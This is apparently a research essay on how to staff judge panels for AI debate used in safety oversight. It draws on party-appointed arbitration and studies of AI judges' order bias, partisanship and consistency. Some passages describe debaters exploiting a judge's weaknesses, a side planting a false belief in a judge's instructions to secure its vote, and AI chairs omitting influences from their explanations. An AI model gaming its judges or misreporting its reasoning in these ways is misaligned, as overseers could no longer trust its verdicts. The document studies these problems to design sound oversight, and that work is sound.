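The most concrete part of Rogers's argument is that a partisan member can have knowledge that the rest of the tribunal lacks. In an example from the legal scholar Won Kidane, a witness calls an identity card yellow, while the written pleadings describe it as orange. Two European arbitrators are inclined to disbelieve him. An African appointee from the same background as the party that called the witness can explain that in many African cultures "yellow" covers a range of colours including orange.

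In another of Rogers's examples, a party from Hong Kong asks the tribunal to help the two sides settle, and its American opponent calls the request a delaying tactic. An appointee from Singapore can tell the tribunal that parties in much of Asia expect arbitrators to combine mediation with arbitration, while an American appointee may press the objection. She distinguishes this role from that of a party's lawyer. The appointee contributes an understanding of the party's legal culture and need not argue that the party should win.

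Both examples illustrate such mistakes but do not show how often tribunals make them. BLP's *Party Appointed Arbitrators* (2017), which reports the survey on confidence in party appointment, mentions the view that defenders exaggerate the cultural argument when both parties are companies trading in a global market. The companies' executives and lawyers may have more in common with one another than with most people in their own countries.

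A tribunal can also get varied perspectives without letting the parties appoint its members. In *‘If Everyone Is Thinking Alike, Then No One Is Thinking’*, Allen, Díaz Córdova and Hall argue that differences in how arbitrators think reduce the risk of biased decisions. They ask institutions and practitioners to consider a wider range of candidates. A party probably has a better idea of which parts of its case outsiders will misunderstand, but it also has a reason to choose someone who will take its side as well as explain those parts.

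The equivalent gap between AI judges would be in specialist knowledge. A hospital debating the safety of a diagnostic system might appoint a clinician, or a model trained on clinical records, able to recognise that an abbreviation in the evidence has a local meaning. If both sides appointed general-purpose models trained on much the same text, neither would be likely to have knowledge the chair lacked.

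### When the chair stops listening

An appointee who is too obviously partisan may lose the chair's attention. *Influence in investor-state dispute settlement* (Cahill-O’Callaghan, Howard and Brekoulakis, 2023) examines what makes an arbitrator influential during deliberations, drawing on interviews with 96 arbitrators, lawyers and officials of arbitral institutions.

Lawyers who appoint arbitrators tended to want someone who could persuade the tribunal to adopt a particular position. Arbitrators generally thought instead that an appointee should make sure the tribunal heard and understood the party's case, without necessarily favouring it. In their experience, influence came from hard work, tact and "intellectual honesty" as well as from reputation. One said that any chair would be "glad and relieved" to have a colleague who had read the papers properly. A relative newcomer said he countered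 more senior colleagues by learning the record well enough to give five factual reasons why they were wrong.

Open bias reduced an arbitrator's influence on the others. One arbitrator recalled a colleague whose prejudice so annoyed the other two that they did exactly the opposite of what he wanted. Another said that when he chaired a tribunal with a clearly partial colleague, "you tend not to listen to that person", even though the person might be right. The law firm White & Case warns clients against appointing a "rubber stamp", because the other arbitrators will treat the tribunal as having only two members.

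These are recollections, and arbitrators have professional reasons to say that bias backfires. Still, the comment about not listening is more credible because it reflects badly on arbitrators, since it describes a chair ignoring points that may be correct. A party that appoints a partisan can therefore damage its own case even when it deserves to win, which makes the verdict less accurate.

Sides would have even less reason to appoint an obvious partisan if appointees had no vote. A nonvoting adviser can affect the decision only by influencing the voting members, so a side that appointed an obvious partisan would gain nothing and might lose a useful voice.

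Arbitrators can also influence each other for reasons unrelated to the merits. Rogers compares the chair to a fulcrum with the two appointees as counterweights, but the comparison holds only if the appointees have equal influence. One arbitrator told Cahill-O'Callaghan and colleagues that parties try to "stack the deck" with an appointee who will dominate the others. Another said that arbitrators tend to go along with the biggest name, and a third found it hard to challenge colleagues who asserted their age and experience. A chair might therefore follow the more eminent appointee and mistake that for the result of a fair contest.

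The organiser of an AI panel can prevent some of this by hiding the models' names and giving both appointees the same computing budget and word limit. The organiser could also pass objections to the chair anonymously and require each objection to quote the transcript passage it relies on. The chair could often guess who wrote an objection by looking at which side it helped, but would still have to address the quoted passage.

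An appointee's diligence is also less useful when the judges are AIs. A human appointee can help a busy chair by reading documents the chair has only skimmed. An AI chair can process the whole transcript itself, so an appointee helps only if it notices or understands something the chair missed.

### Discussion among AI judges

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested whether discussion makes AI judges more or less biased. A judge model scored two answers to the same question, then a critic model commented on the judgment and gave its own scores. The instructions encouraged the critic to disagree, as Janis's devil's advocate would. The judge could keep or revise its scores over three rounds, and its last judgment was the verdict. The test used 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and 439 pairs from a second dataset.

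They measured bias by changing something that should not matter and counting how often the verdict stayed the same. They swapped the order of the answers, padded one of them, or added a sentence saying most people preferred one. In a fourth test, they asked the models to work through the question before judging. On all four tests, consistency fell after the first round of discussion and recovered little in later rounds.

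The table gives the percentage of verdicts on MT-Bench that stayed the same when the order of the answers changed. The order-blind critic in the last two rows is a Qwen model that the researchers modified with PINE, a method that removes any preference based on an answer's position.

| Judge | Critic | No discussion | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
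| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 79.3 | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2 | 59.4 | 61.7 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | Order-blind critic | 79.3 | 81.7 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Order-blind critic | 81.4 | 80.2 | 82.1 |

The choice of critic mattered a great deal. After one round, the same Qwen judge lost 17.8 points with DeepSeek-V3 as its critic and 1.8 points with Llama. A critic without the bias mostly preserved or improved the judge's consistency, although on the second dataset the Llama judge was less consistent after three rounds with such a critic (78.8 percent) than with no discussion (82.3 percent).

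Ma and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies bias, but some of the effect may be instability. Their measure counts every changed verdict, including changes that don't systematically favour either answer. DeepSeek-V3's largest fall on MT-Bench, from 88.3 to 75.8 percent, came when the models had to reason before judging, a requirement that does not obviously help either answer. After a forceful objection, a judge may become less sure and change its verdict more or less at random. That would still be harmful in an AI debate, because random changes reduce accuracy more when the judge is usually right. Unlike a shared bias, though, random changes would average out over several judges.

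The researchers measured consistency, not accuracy, so the critics may also have corrected some mistakes. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may hold their positions better. A single critic who always attacks the judge's first opinion pushes the judge in one direction, whereas on a party-appointed panel one appointee would usually defend that opinion while the other attacked it.

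The same paper tested an arrangement with no discussion. Several models judged each pair separately, and a meta-judge read their written judgments and either picked the best one or wrote its own. Consistency was typically within 2 percent of a single judge's. But when GPT-4o mini wrote its own verdict after reading all four models' judgments, its consistency when the order changed rose from 79.3 to 85.4 percent on the second dataset.

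A chair with two appointees would have only two opinions to read, and meta-judges that read two judgments were significantly less consistent than single judges. Still, GPT-4o mini was much more consistent on MT-Bench after reading its own judgment and the Qwen model's (76.2 percent) than after one round of argument with a critic (66.7 percent). Neither judgment came from a partisan, however, and the paper does not test how a meta-judge handles two opinions that always conflict.

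These results suggest that appointees should write their opinions separately before the chair reads them. One sentence about what most people preferred changed between 22 and 27 percent of single judges' verdicts on MT-Bench, although ordinary instability may explain some of these changes. An AI judge may treat a reported majority as evidence, and separate opinions would keep the appointees from influencing each other in this way. But the appointees could not correct the chair's reasoning, because they would write before seeing it.

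### Letting the debaters answer a draft verdict

Nobody at the meetings on the Bay of Pigs invasion had the job of arguing against it. In an AI debate, the debaters already argue against each other's answers, so an appointee who repeats their arguments adds little. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, even the debaters' own later rebuttals changed few verdicts.

An appointee, however, can hear how the chair understood the debate after it has closed. Suppose the chair says during deliberation that the auditor never answered the developer's point about test coverage, when the auditor answered it in the second round. The debaters cannot correct the mistake because they do not know the chair has made it, but an appointee can point to the passage. As in the example of the yellow identity card, the chance to correct such a mistake is the best reason to include someone from each side in the deliberation.

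A simpler procedure would have much the same benefit. The chair writes a draft verdict with reasons, each debater gets one short reply, and the chair then issues the final verdict. The debaters have already worked through the case and know where their own answers are in the transcript. Neither side has to appoint a judge, so there are no partisan votes to cancel out. It should also take less work than having two more judges read the whole debate and confer.

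Replies could unsettle good verdicts as well as bad ones. If only the losing debater replied, the procedure would closely resemble the one Ma and colleagues tested, in which a judge stated an opinion and a critic attacked it. They found a sharp loss of consistency. Letting both debaters reply would balance the pressure. The organiser could also bar new arguments, limit replies to places where the draft misstates or overlooks something in the transcript, and allow the chair to change the verdict only after confirming the mistake.

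If debaters received draft verdicts during training, they would see how the judge reasons and could exploit its weaknesses more easily. A developer could use draft verdicts only in debates that are meant to get a particular decision right and whose results are not used for training.

Neither debaters nor appointees can correct an influence that the chair does not disclose. The explanations in *The Judge Who Never Admits* left out source labels that had swayed the verdict, and a chair's draft verdict would probably do the same. An appointee can question the chair, but the chair's answers may be no more complete than its draft. Rerunning the debate with the order or the labels changed would be a better way to find hidden influences.

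Appointees have an advantage when a side does not trust the chair to write an honest draft. A regulator may want its own representative to see that the chair has considered all the evidence, which is not possible by replying to the draft. A human appointee may also notice a practical misunderstanding that both AI debaters share with an AI chair.

A researcher could compare the two procedures by giving the chair draft verdicts to revise in debates with known answers. Half of the drafts would be sound, and half would contain a planted misreading of the transcript that led to the wrong answer. In one condition the chair would confer with an appointee from each side, in another it would read replies from both debaters, and in a third it would check the draft alone. In each condition, k would be the share of wrong drafts the chair corrected, and h would be the share of sound drafts it overturned.

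## Dividing the seats between people and AI

A panel of three can mix people and AI judges, and the division of seats largely determines whether a person can change the verdict. If a developer and an outside auditor are debating a system's safety, each could name an AI judge, with a person as chair, or each could name a person, with an AI as chair. Alternatively, one side, such as the auditor, could name a person while the other names an AI, with an AI as chair.

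### Who decides and what the person reads

A human chair casts the deciding vote whenever the two AI appointees disagree, as they always will if each is fully loyal to the side that chose it. The appointees can still mislead the chair, who has to read their opinions as well as the debate. When Carro and colleagues grouped a person with two AI models, the reading came to at most about 900 words, but a real safety dispute could run to hundreds of pages.

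A chair with little time can check individual claims in an argument. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses this approach mathematically. If an argument rests on 20 claims and one is false, checking a single claim at random finds the error one time in 20. More checks catch more errors, but each is another chance to reject a sound argument by mistake. Someone who gets 95 percent of checks right, and rejects an argument after one failure, might accept a sound argument only about 60 percent of the time after ten checks. A debate can shorten this work, because an opponent who knows which claim is false can point to it.

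On a panel of two human appointees and an AI chair, the chair decides whenever the two people disagree. Both people have to read the whole debate, which doubles the human work, and they can overrule the chair only if they agree. In *Judge AI* (2026), a language model decided legal cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments, and it followed precedent more accurately than the judges had, much as law students did. An AI chair might be similarly strict, which would help a panel apply a written safety standard but could hurt if the standard's writers hadn't foreseen the case.

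A person judging alongside two AI judges is outvoted whenever both choose the other answer. If each AI judge is right 70 percent of the time and their errors are correlated at 0.39, as Kohli measured, they agree in 74 percent of cases. The person has the deciding vote in the other 26 percent. If the person is equally accurate and their errors are independent of the AI judges' errors, the AI judges are right in only 59 percent of the cases where they outvote the person.

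Their agreement may also look more convincing than it should. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that unanimous advisers look the same to a user whether they are all right or all wrong. Two independent judges that are each 70 percent accurate are right 84.5 percent of the time when they agree. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, this falls to 76.9 percent.

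The person might try to persuade the AI judges, but *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) suggests this would be difficult. It used AI models to re-create the film jury in which one dissenter persuades the other eleven. The dissenter played his part in every run, but the other jurors did not change their votes in response, and the most common outcome was a hung jury. Under majority voting, the dissenter would have lost.

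The voting model gives a rough comparison of the three arrangements. The table assumes that every judge is right 70 percent of the time on the merits and that people's mistakes are unrelated to those of AI judges. The correlation is 0.39 between two AI judges and 0.12 between two people. The figure for people is about what Kohli's estimates for human annotators imply. The middle column uses a partisanship of 0.1 for AI appointees who do not know who named them and 0.4 for human appointees who do.

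| Arrangement | Impartial appointees (%) | Estimated partisanship (%) | Fully loyal appointees (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human chair, two AI appointees | 75.1 | 74.2 | 70.0 |
| AI chair, two human appointees | 77.4 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| AI chair, one human and one AI appointee | 75.1 | 72.8 | 70.0 |

Two human appointees would be the best choice if they were impartial, because their mistakes overlap least. At the estimated partisanship of 0.4, the human chair is better by 1.5 points. That advantage disappears if human appointees' partisanship is below about 0.25, which is possible because 0.4 is probably too high for the main verdict. The comparison also depends on human and AI judges being equally accurate.

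### People and AI judges after the same debates

In the study by Carro and colleagues, human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after the debate. About 21 percent of the 92 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only 4 percent switched the other way. AI judges gained less but were far more accurate. GPT-5.2 finished at 90.4 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 at 78.9 percent. The three other large models tested showed changes that could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash went from 92.9 to 96.0 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 91.8 to 91.3, and GPT-4o from 86.4 to 84.9.

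Small open models did badly. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, mainly because the model favoured whichever argument came first. It was right 67.7 percent of the time when the correct argument came first and 27.3 percent when it came second.

A panel's chair needs to reach the right answer, whether or not the debate led them to it. On these questions, any of the larger models would have made a better chair than a typical participant. But the facts were probably in the models' training data, and oversight is most needed on questions that the judge cannot already answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges assessed arguments about a story they could not read, and people outperformed AI judges in every format. Those AI judges are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would do without prior knowledge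 of the facts.

### Leaning on the subject and loyalty to a side

A judge who doubts that vaccines work will tend to favour whichever side argues that they don't. A loyal judge favours the side that appointed them, whatever it argues. A researcher could tell the two judges apart by having the sides swap answers. The judge who doubts vaccines would then switch sides to stay with the same answer, while the loyal judge would not.

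Selection effects usually work through a judge's leanings, and evidence can still change that judge's mind. The affiliation effect is a form of loyalty, so a judge may know the right answer and still vote against it.

To study judges' leanings, Carro and colleagues asked people about a general belief, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, before testing them on a related question, such as American policy towards these aircraft in the 1970s. Few AI judges started out with false beliefs, so they instructed some AI judges to hold a true belief and others a false one.

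If each side appoints a judge who shares its background belief, the gap in accuracy between the two groups is an estimate of partisanship. A gap of 40 percentage points corresponds to b = 0.4.

| Judge | Accuracy with the true belief, before and after debate (%) | Accuracy with the false belief, before and after debate (%) | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7, 70.2 | 20.0, 44.4 | 41.7 | 25.8 |
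| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4, 93.4 | 13.1, 8.1 | 78.3 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4, 99.5 | 16.7, 5.6 | 69.7 | 93.9 |
| GPT-4o | 89.9, 94.9 | 17.7, 26.8 | 72.2 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0, 100.0 | 6.1, 7.6 | 92.9 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0, 100.0 | 3.5, 20.2 | 93.4 | 79.8 |

The debates narrowed the gap among people but widened it for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2. Each human group had fewer than 50 people, so the final figure for people is uncertain by about 20 points either way. The AI judges may partly have been following their instructions, which told them to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Whatever the reason, a side that could write its judge's instructions could secure a nearly certain vote by planting one false belief, without mentioning which side the judge was supposed to favour.

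In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims about the disease after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultation with one copy. Both formats had three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. A session took about 11 minutes.

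| Judges | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | Before consultancy (%) | After consultancy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

After a debate, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so a judge with a known outlook need not be a worse judge. But the groups could still have opposite biases, with sceptics wrongly accepting alarming claims about vaccines as often as mainstream judges wrongly reject them. To measure how much a side gains from appointing a sceptic, a researcher would have to compare the groups' accuracy separately on claims that favour each outlook.

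Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o profiles of the participants, including their age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. With a profile, GPT-4o judged correctly 78.5 percent of the time when the debaters also knew the profile and 77.3 percent when they did not. Without a profile, it was right 69.8 percent of the time, about the same as the people.

The profiles did not make the model vote more like the people they described. It agreed with them in 66.1 percent of debates with a profile and 67.9 percent without one, so its higher accuracy with profiles does not show that AI judges do better when they have a point of view. Something other than copying each person's leanings must have raised its accuracy, perhaps the prompt's effect on how carefully the model weighed the arguments.

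People and AI judges also make fairly different mistakes. These agreement rates and the accuracy figures together imply an error correlation of roughly 0.12 to 0.24 between them, below the 0.39 that Kohli found between AI judges. This supports including a person on an AI panel, although the table of arrangements assumes no correlation and so makes every mixed panel look slightly better than it would be.

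### Panels of three to seven judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether panels do better when their members vote separately or deliberate. They built equal numbers of AI panels whose majority held the true belief and panels whose majority held the false one, so most started near 50 percent. In the table, the voting rows count panel decisions, and the deliberation rows count members' individual answers, except where the panel had to agree.

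| Panel | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) | After deliberation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 | |
| Three people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | |
| Two to four people, deliberation | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Three copies of Claude, majority vote | 50.5 | 53.8 | |
| Seven copies of Claude, majority vote | 52.5 | 56.3 | |
| Three copies of Claude, deliberation | 51.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
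| Three copies of Claude, required to agree | 50.8 | 49.0 | 44.0 |
| Seven copies of Claude, deliberation | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| Three varied AI judges, deliberation | 59.9 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
| Seven varied AI judges, deliberation | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |

The human voting panels never met, because the researchers formed them afterwards from people who had read the same debate. In the experiments these people came from, individuals were right about 58.6 percent of the time after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority 62.8 percent of the time. The panels' majorities were actually correct 62.5 percent of the time, which suggests that their members' mistakes overlapped little. Weighting votes by confidence helped slightly, since confident people were more often right. Such weighting would be risky with AI judges, whose confidence tracked the belief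 given in their instructions more closely than the truth.

Seven AI judges were not reliably better than three. When three copies of Claude deliberated freely, judges in the minority changed their answers 25 percent of the time and judges in the majority 8 percent. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54 and 5 percent. Minority judges who were right changed their answers somewhat more often than those who were wrong, although chance could explain the difference.

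Deliberation helped the panel of seven varied judges, where correct minorities held out better and mistaken ones gave way more often. Those judges were different models given different demographic profiles, so either difference could explain the improvement. A mixed panel should probably vote before it deliberates and should never require unanimity, because a lone person who is right would be under pressure to give in.

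### Do opposed advisers correct a human chair?

A human chair who hears from an AI appointee on each side could discover a mistake, or could defend an existing view using arguments from the appointee who agrees with it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two relevant studies. Participants knew that an AI model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", which is roughly what a chair would believe about a capable developer's system.

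In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave an initial answer, questioned a model that was right on three of the four, and answered again. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Their final answers were 73 percent correct, compared with 69 percent for the others, a difference too small to establish a benefit. The model alone scored 75 percent.

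The arguments did help when the model was wrong, and they made people less inclined to move towards its answer in general. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, but it is relevant here because people are given seats to correct a trusted system's mistakes.

The second study gave people more time and better sources. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer and then researching online for about 20 minutes. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. That half scored 73 percent, and the other half scored 74 percent. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, and a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Ten people who worked without any AI also scored 73 percent, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

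The second study had no opposing adviser, so it shows what can happen when a chair hears one answer first and then looks for evidence to support it. The models in both studies are also several generations old. A current model would be wrong less often, but its wrong answers would probably be more persuasive and therefore harder for a chair to catch.

A chair who starts with a firm but wrong view seems less likely to correct it. In the debates run by Rahman and colleagues, people who started with the wrong answer corrected it 62 percent of the time if their confidence was low, 50 percent if it was moderate and 33 percent if it was strong. A chair should therefore hear both appointees before settling on an answer and, if possible, before learning which answer the developer's system gave.

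Carro and colleagues ran the closest test of a human chair with opposed AI panelists, a mixed deliberation held after a debate. The discussion mostly strengthened views people already held. Of 105 people, 90 kept their answers, nine switched from wrong to right and six from right to wrong, while average confidence rose from 71 to 76 out of 100.

Those switches corrected 19 percent of the wrong answers and overturned 11 percent of the right ones. This helped the group slightly, because 46 percent of them were wrong at the start. At the same rates, a chair who began with 70 percent accuracy would fall to about 68 percent. Fifteen switches are too few to estimate either rate well, but they provide no evidence that opposed advisers would add the 8.4 points that two impartial and independent colleagues add in the voting model.

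It is also unclear how loyal the AI colleagues were. The researchers assigned each one an answer to argue for, which resembles loyalty, but they also described them as judges with opposed beliefs about the subject. When the two models gave their own verdicts, they agreed in about a third of the rooms, which fully loyal judges would never do. If the panels had voted, the person would have cast the deciding vote in the other two thirds.

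### Which seats people should take

For questions that AI judges cannot already answer, the evidence slightly favours a human chair with two AI appointees. Debate corrected many people's false beliefs, but it often left AI judges' false beliefs in place or reinforced them. The organiser can also avoid telling an AI appointee which side appointed it, and this is much harder to hide from a person. A single human appointee on a panel with two AI judges, one of them the chair, makes different mistakes from theirs but is outvoted whenever they share an error.

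The preference for a human chair is weak because no experiment has compared the three arrangements or let the sides name any of the judges. The human chair's lead of 1.5 points in the voting model depends on an uncertain estimate of how partisan human appointees would be. The lead also disappears if the AI is a better judge. If the appointees are fully loyal to their sides, a human chair as accurate as the participants in Carro and colleagues' study would be right 58 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for an AI chair as accurate as GPT-5.2. When tests on similar questions show a gap that large, the AI should have the deciding vote, though the two human appointees could still overrule it by voting together.

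If enough people are available, a panel of three who vote separately may be better than one person with two AI advisers. In Carro and colleagues' data, the panels were right 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 57.1 percent for people who deliberated with two opposed models. The comparison is loose because these were partly different people reading different debates. A human panel also avoids relying on AI judges whose errors the debaters may have learned to exploit.

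## Choosing a neutral chair

When each appointee votes for its own side, the chair decides the case alone, so a side can gain a great deal by influencing the choice of chair. In arbitration, the parties or their appointees may agree on a chair, an institution may appoint one, the parties may strike names from a list, or the chair may be drawn at random.

### Agreement, appointment and random draw

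When the parties choose the chair themselves, they propose names until both accept one. Each party has to know the candidates well enough to notice a bias towards its opponent. The simplest way to game the process is to reject every name until time runs out, which a party might do if it expects the fallback procedure to give it a better chair.

Even a chair whom both parties accepted may lean towards one of them. *Reputational Concerns in Arbitration* (Iossa, 2007) models a dispute in which only one party is likely to need an arbitrator again. Parties tend to be optimistic about their own cases, so they take a favourable ruling as a sign of competence. An arbitrator who cannot work out the right answer therefore does best by ruling for the party that may hire again. This incentive disappears if both parties are regular customers. A company that sells AI judges might likewise care more about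 pleasing a developer that buys thousands of verdicts a year than about pleasing an auditor that needs one.

If the appointees choose the chair, they can use their knowledge of the field, and they are unlikely to agree on a known partisan. That fits the evidence that arbitrators who dissent are later appointed chair less often. But an appointee can reject candidates on its side's behalf, and the two may make deals over the chair. They may also fail to agree, as in the insurance dispute over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that led to *Halliburton Company v Chubb Bermuda Insurance Ltd*. An English court had to choose the chair, and it picked a candidate whom Chubb, the insurer, had proposed and Halliburton had opposed. He later accepted other appointments arising from the same spill, including one from Chubb, without telling Halliburton. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that he should have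 disclosed them but did not remove him.

An institution that knows the candidates well can appoint a chair even if the sides know nothing about them. However, a side may try to influence the institution, or choose one that suits it. *Does Information about Arbitrators’ Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?* (Klement and Neeman, 2012) discusses disputes over internet domain names, where the complaining trademark owner chooses which of several approved providers will handle the case. The provider picks a single arbitrator unless either party asks for a panel of three. Each side then appoints one member, and the third comes from a list that both sides review.

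A study by Michael Geist found that complainants won 83 percent of cases before single arbitrators and 60 percent before panels of three. Single arbitrators with unusually large caseloads were also much more likely than others to rule for complainants. Providers competing for complainants' business have a reason to give more cases to arbitrators who favor complainants. But domain owners with strong cases may be more likely to ask for a panel, which would explain part of the gap between single arbitrators and panels.

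If the chair is drawn at random, the sides don't need to know anything about the candidates, and they can manipulate the choice only by influencing who is in the pool. Opposite biases balance out over many cases, but the chair in any one case may be strongly biased.

ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, combines several of these methods. Under its current rules, set out in *Chapter II Establishment of the Tribunal* (2024), the parties jointly appoint the chair (called the president of the tribunal). They can jointly ask ICSID's secretary-general for help. If seats are still empty 90 days after ICSID registers the case, or after another period the parties have agreed, either party can ask the president of the World Bank, who always heads ICSID's Administrative Council, to fill them. The World Bank president consults the parties as far as possible and appoints the chair last.

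ICSID's *Selection and Appointment of Tribunal Members* describes a ballot held before such an appointment under the previous (2006) rules. Both parties receive a form naming several candidates. ICSID also runs a list procedure, in which the parties strike names from a shortlist. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, criticises ICSID for recording the results as appointments by the parties, because this hides ICSID's part in choosing the names.

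ICSID also keeps a standing panel of arbitrators. Each member state may name four people to it, and the head of the Administrative Council may name ten. According to ICSID's *Considerations for States on Panel Designations* (2025), it uses the panel mostly to appoint chairs and the committees that hear requests to annul awards. Governments are often respondents in ICSID cases, so one side of these disputes helps choose the pool of potential chairs, although investors' home states name people too.

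### Striking names from a list

Many arbitration institutions send both sides the same list and let each strike some names without giving reasons. An earlier paper by Klement and Neeman, *Private Selection and Arbitration Neutrality* (2010), describes several versions of this procedure. Only some institutions limit the number of strikes. If several names remain, the institution may choose one itself or combine the two sides' rankings.

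Suppose five candidates' leanings are scored −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2, where positive scores favour side A and negative scores favour side B. Each side strikes two candidates. If both sides know the scores, A strikes −2 and −1, B strikes +1 and +2, and the neutral candidate remains.

If only A knows the candidates' leanings and A strikes first, it removes −2 and −1. B then strikes two of the other three at random, so the chair leans +1 on average. B does even worse if it strikes first, because its random strikes leave three candidates and A keeps the one who favours A most. That candidate leans +2 in six of the ten possible cases, +1 in three and 0 in one, for an average of +1.5.

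The table shows how this affects verdicts if the chair decides alone and is right 70 percent of the time when judging on the merits. Each step of lean counts as 0.2 of partisanship, so the most biased candidates match the 0.4 estimated from the experiment on human arbitrators. Side A is right in half the cases.

| Who knows the leanings | Chair's average lean | A wins (%) | Verdict correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
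| Both sides | 0 | 50 | 70.0 |
| Only A, which strikes first | +1 | 60 | 66.0 |
| Only A, which strikes second | +1.5 | 65 | 64.0 |
| Neither side | 0 | 50 | 65.2 |

When neither side knows the candidates' leanings, striking names is equivalent to picking the chair at random. A random pick favours neither side on average, but four of the five candidates have some bias, and the verdict is about as likely to be wrong as when only A knows the leanings. Striking makes the panel more accurate only if both sides know whom to strike.

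de Clippel, Eliaz and Knight, in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, studied sides that know the candidates and each other's preferences. They examined a common procedure called veto-rank, in which both sides act at the same time. With five candidates, each side strikes two and ranks the other three, and the candidate with the best combined rank among those nobody struck becomes the arbitrator.

Honest rankings produce good results, but a side can sometimes gain by being dishonest. Suppose A ranks the candidates P, Q, R, S, T, and B ranks them Q, P, R, S, T. If both are honest, they strike S and T, and a lottery decides between P and Q. A could secure P by striking Q instead of S. But if B does the same and strikes P, both sides lose their two favourites and get R.

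De Clippel and colleagues set two standards for choosing an arbitrator. No other candidate should be better for both sides, and neither side should get anyone worse than its own middle choice. They prove that no procedure in which both sides act at once can guarantee meeting both standards when each side responds as well as it can to the other. They propose shortlisting instead, in which one side picks three of the five candidates and the other chooses the arbitrator from those three. In theory, shortlisting always meets both standards.

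Researchers tested the two procedures on 158 students, who played 40 rounds with five options worth between nothing and a dollar. Only 26 to 50 percent of players in the veto-rank games were honest, depending on the preferences they had been given. The table shows how often the outcome failed at least one standard.

| The two sides' preferences | Veto-rank (%) | Shortlisting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 27 | 18 |
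| Opposed only on the best two options | 9 | 3 |
| Opposed on the best three, with a shared second choice | 12 | 11 |
| Partly opposed throughout | 21 | 10 |

When preferences were completely opposed, shortlisting did better than veto-rank only among inexperienced players. Among those who faced these preferences late in the session, the failure rate fell to 11 percent with veto-rank and 13 percent with shortlisting. When preferences were partly opposed throughout, players did not do better with veto-rank after practice. It failed 24 percent of the time late in the session, compared with 6 percent for shortlisting. The sides in an AI debate could well have partly opposed preferences, since both might want a chair who understands the subject but disagree about which way the chair should lean.

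Shortlisting helped little when the sides had an obvious compromise. Some players left the shared second choice off the shortlist to force their own favourite on the other side. Their opponents sometimes retaliated by choosing an option that was worse for both. AI systems might not retaliate this way, but the organisations behind them could.

Shortlisting doesn't protect an uninformed side either. Offering three names is the same as striking two before the other side strikes two, so the average leans are still +1 and +1.5.

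### When one side knows the candidates better

Disputes between American investors and their brokers are a large natural test of this problem. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which administers arbitration of these disputes, generates a random list of arbitrators, and each side strikes some of them. Most investors bring only one case, but brokerage firms return repeatedly and reportedly keep private rankings of arbitrators to guide their strikes.

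*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) analysed about 5,000 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. Some arbitrators consistently awarded more than others in similar cases. An arbitrator one standard deviation more favourable to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

Arbitrators who favoured the industry were 50 percent more likely to be chosen than those who favoured consumers. If both sides had known the arbitrators equally well, the two groups should have been chosen about equally often. In cases where the researchers could see the whole list, firms were better than investors at removing arbitrators who favoured the other side. Firms with more experience of arbitration had a greater advantage, and investors reduced that advantage by hiring lawyers who specialised in arbitration.

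The researchers also modelled the market to estimate how much the procedure costs investors. Choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award by about $60,000. Roughly 40 percent of that difference arises because arbitrators earn money only when chosen, so they compete to avoid the firms' strikes and the whole pool shifts towards the industry. In the five-candidate example, such competition might move every candidate one step towards A, giving a list from −1 to +3. The chair would then lean +1 even if both sides were fully informed.

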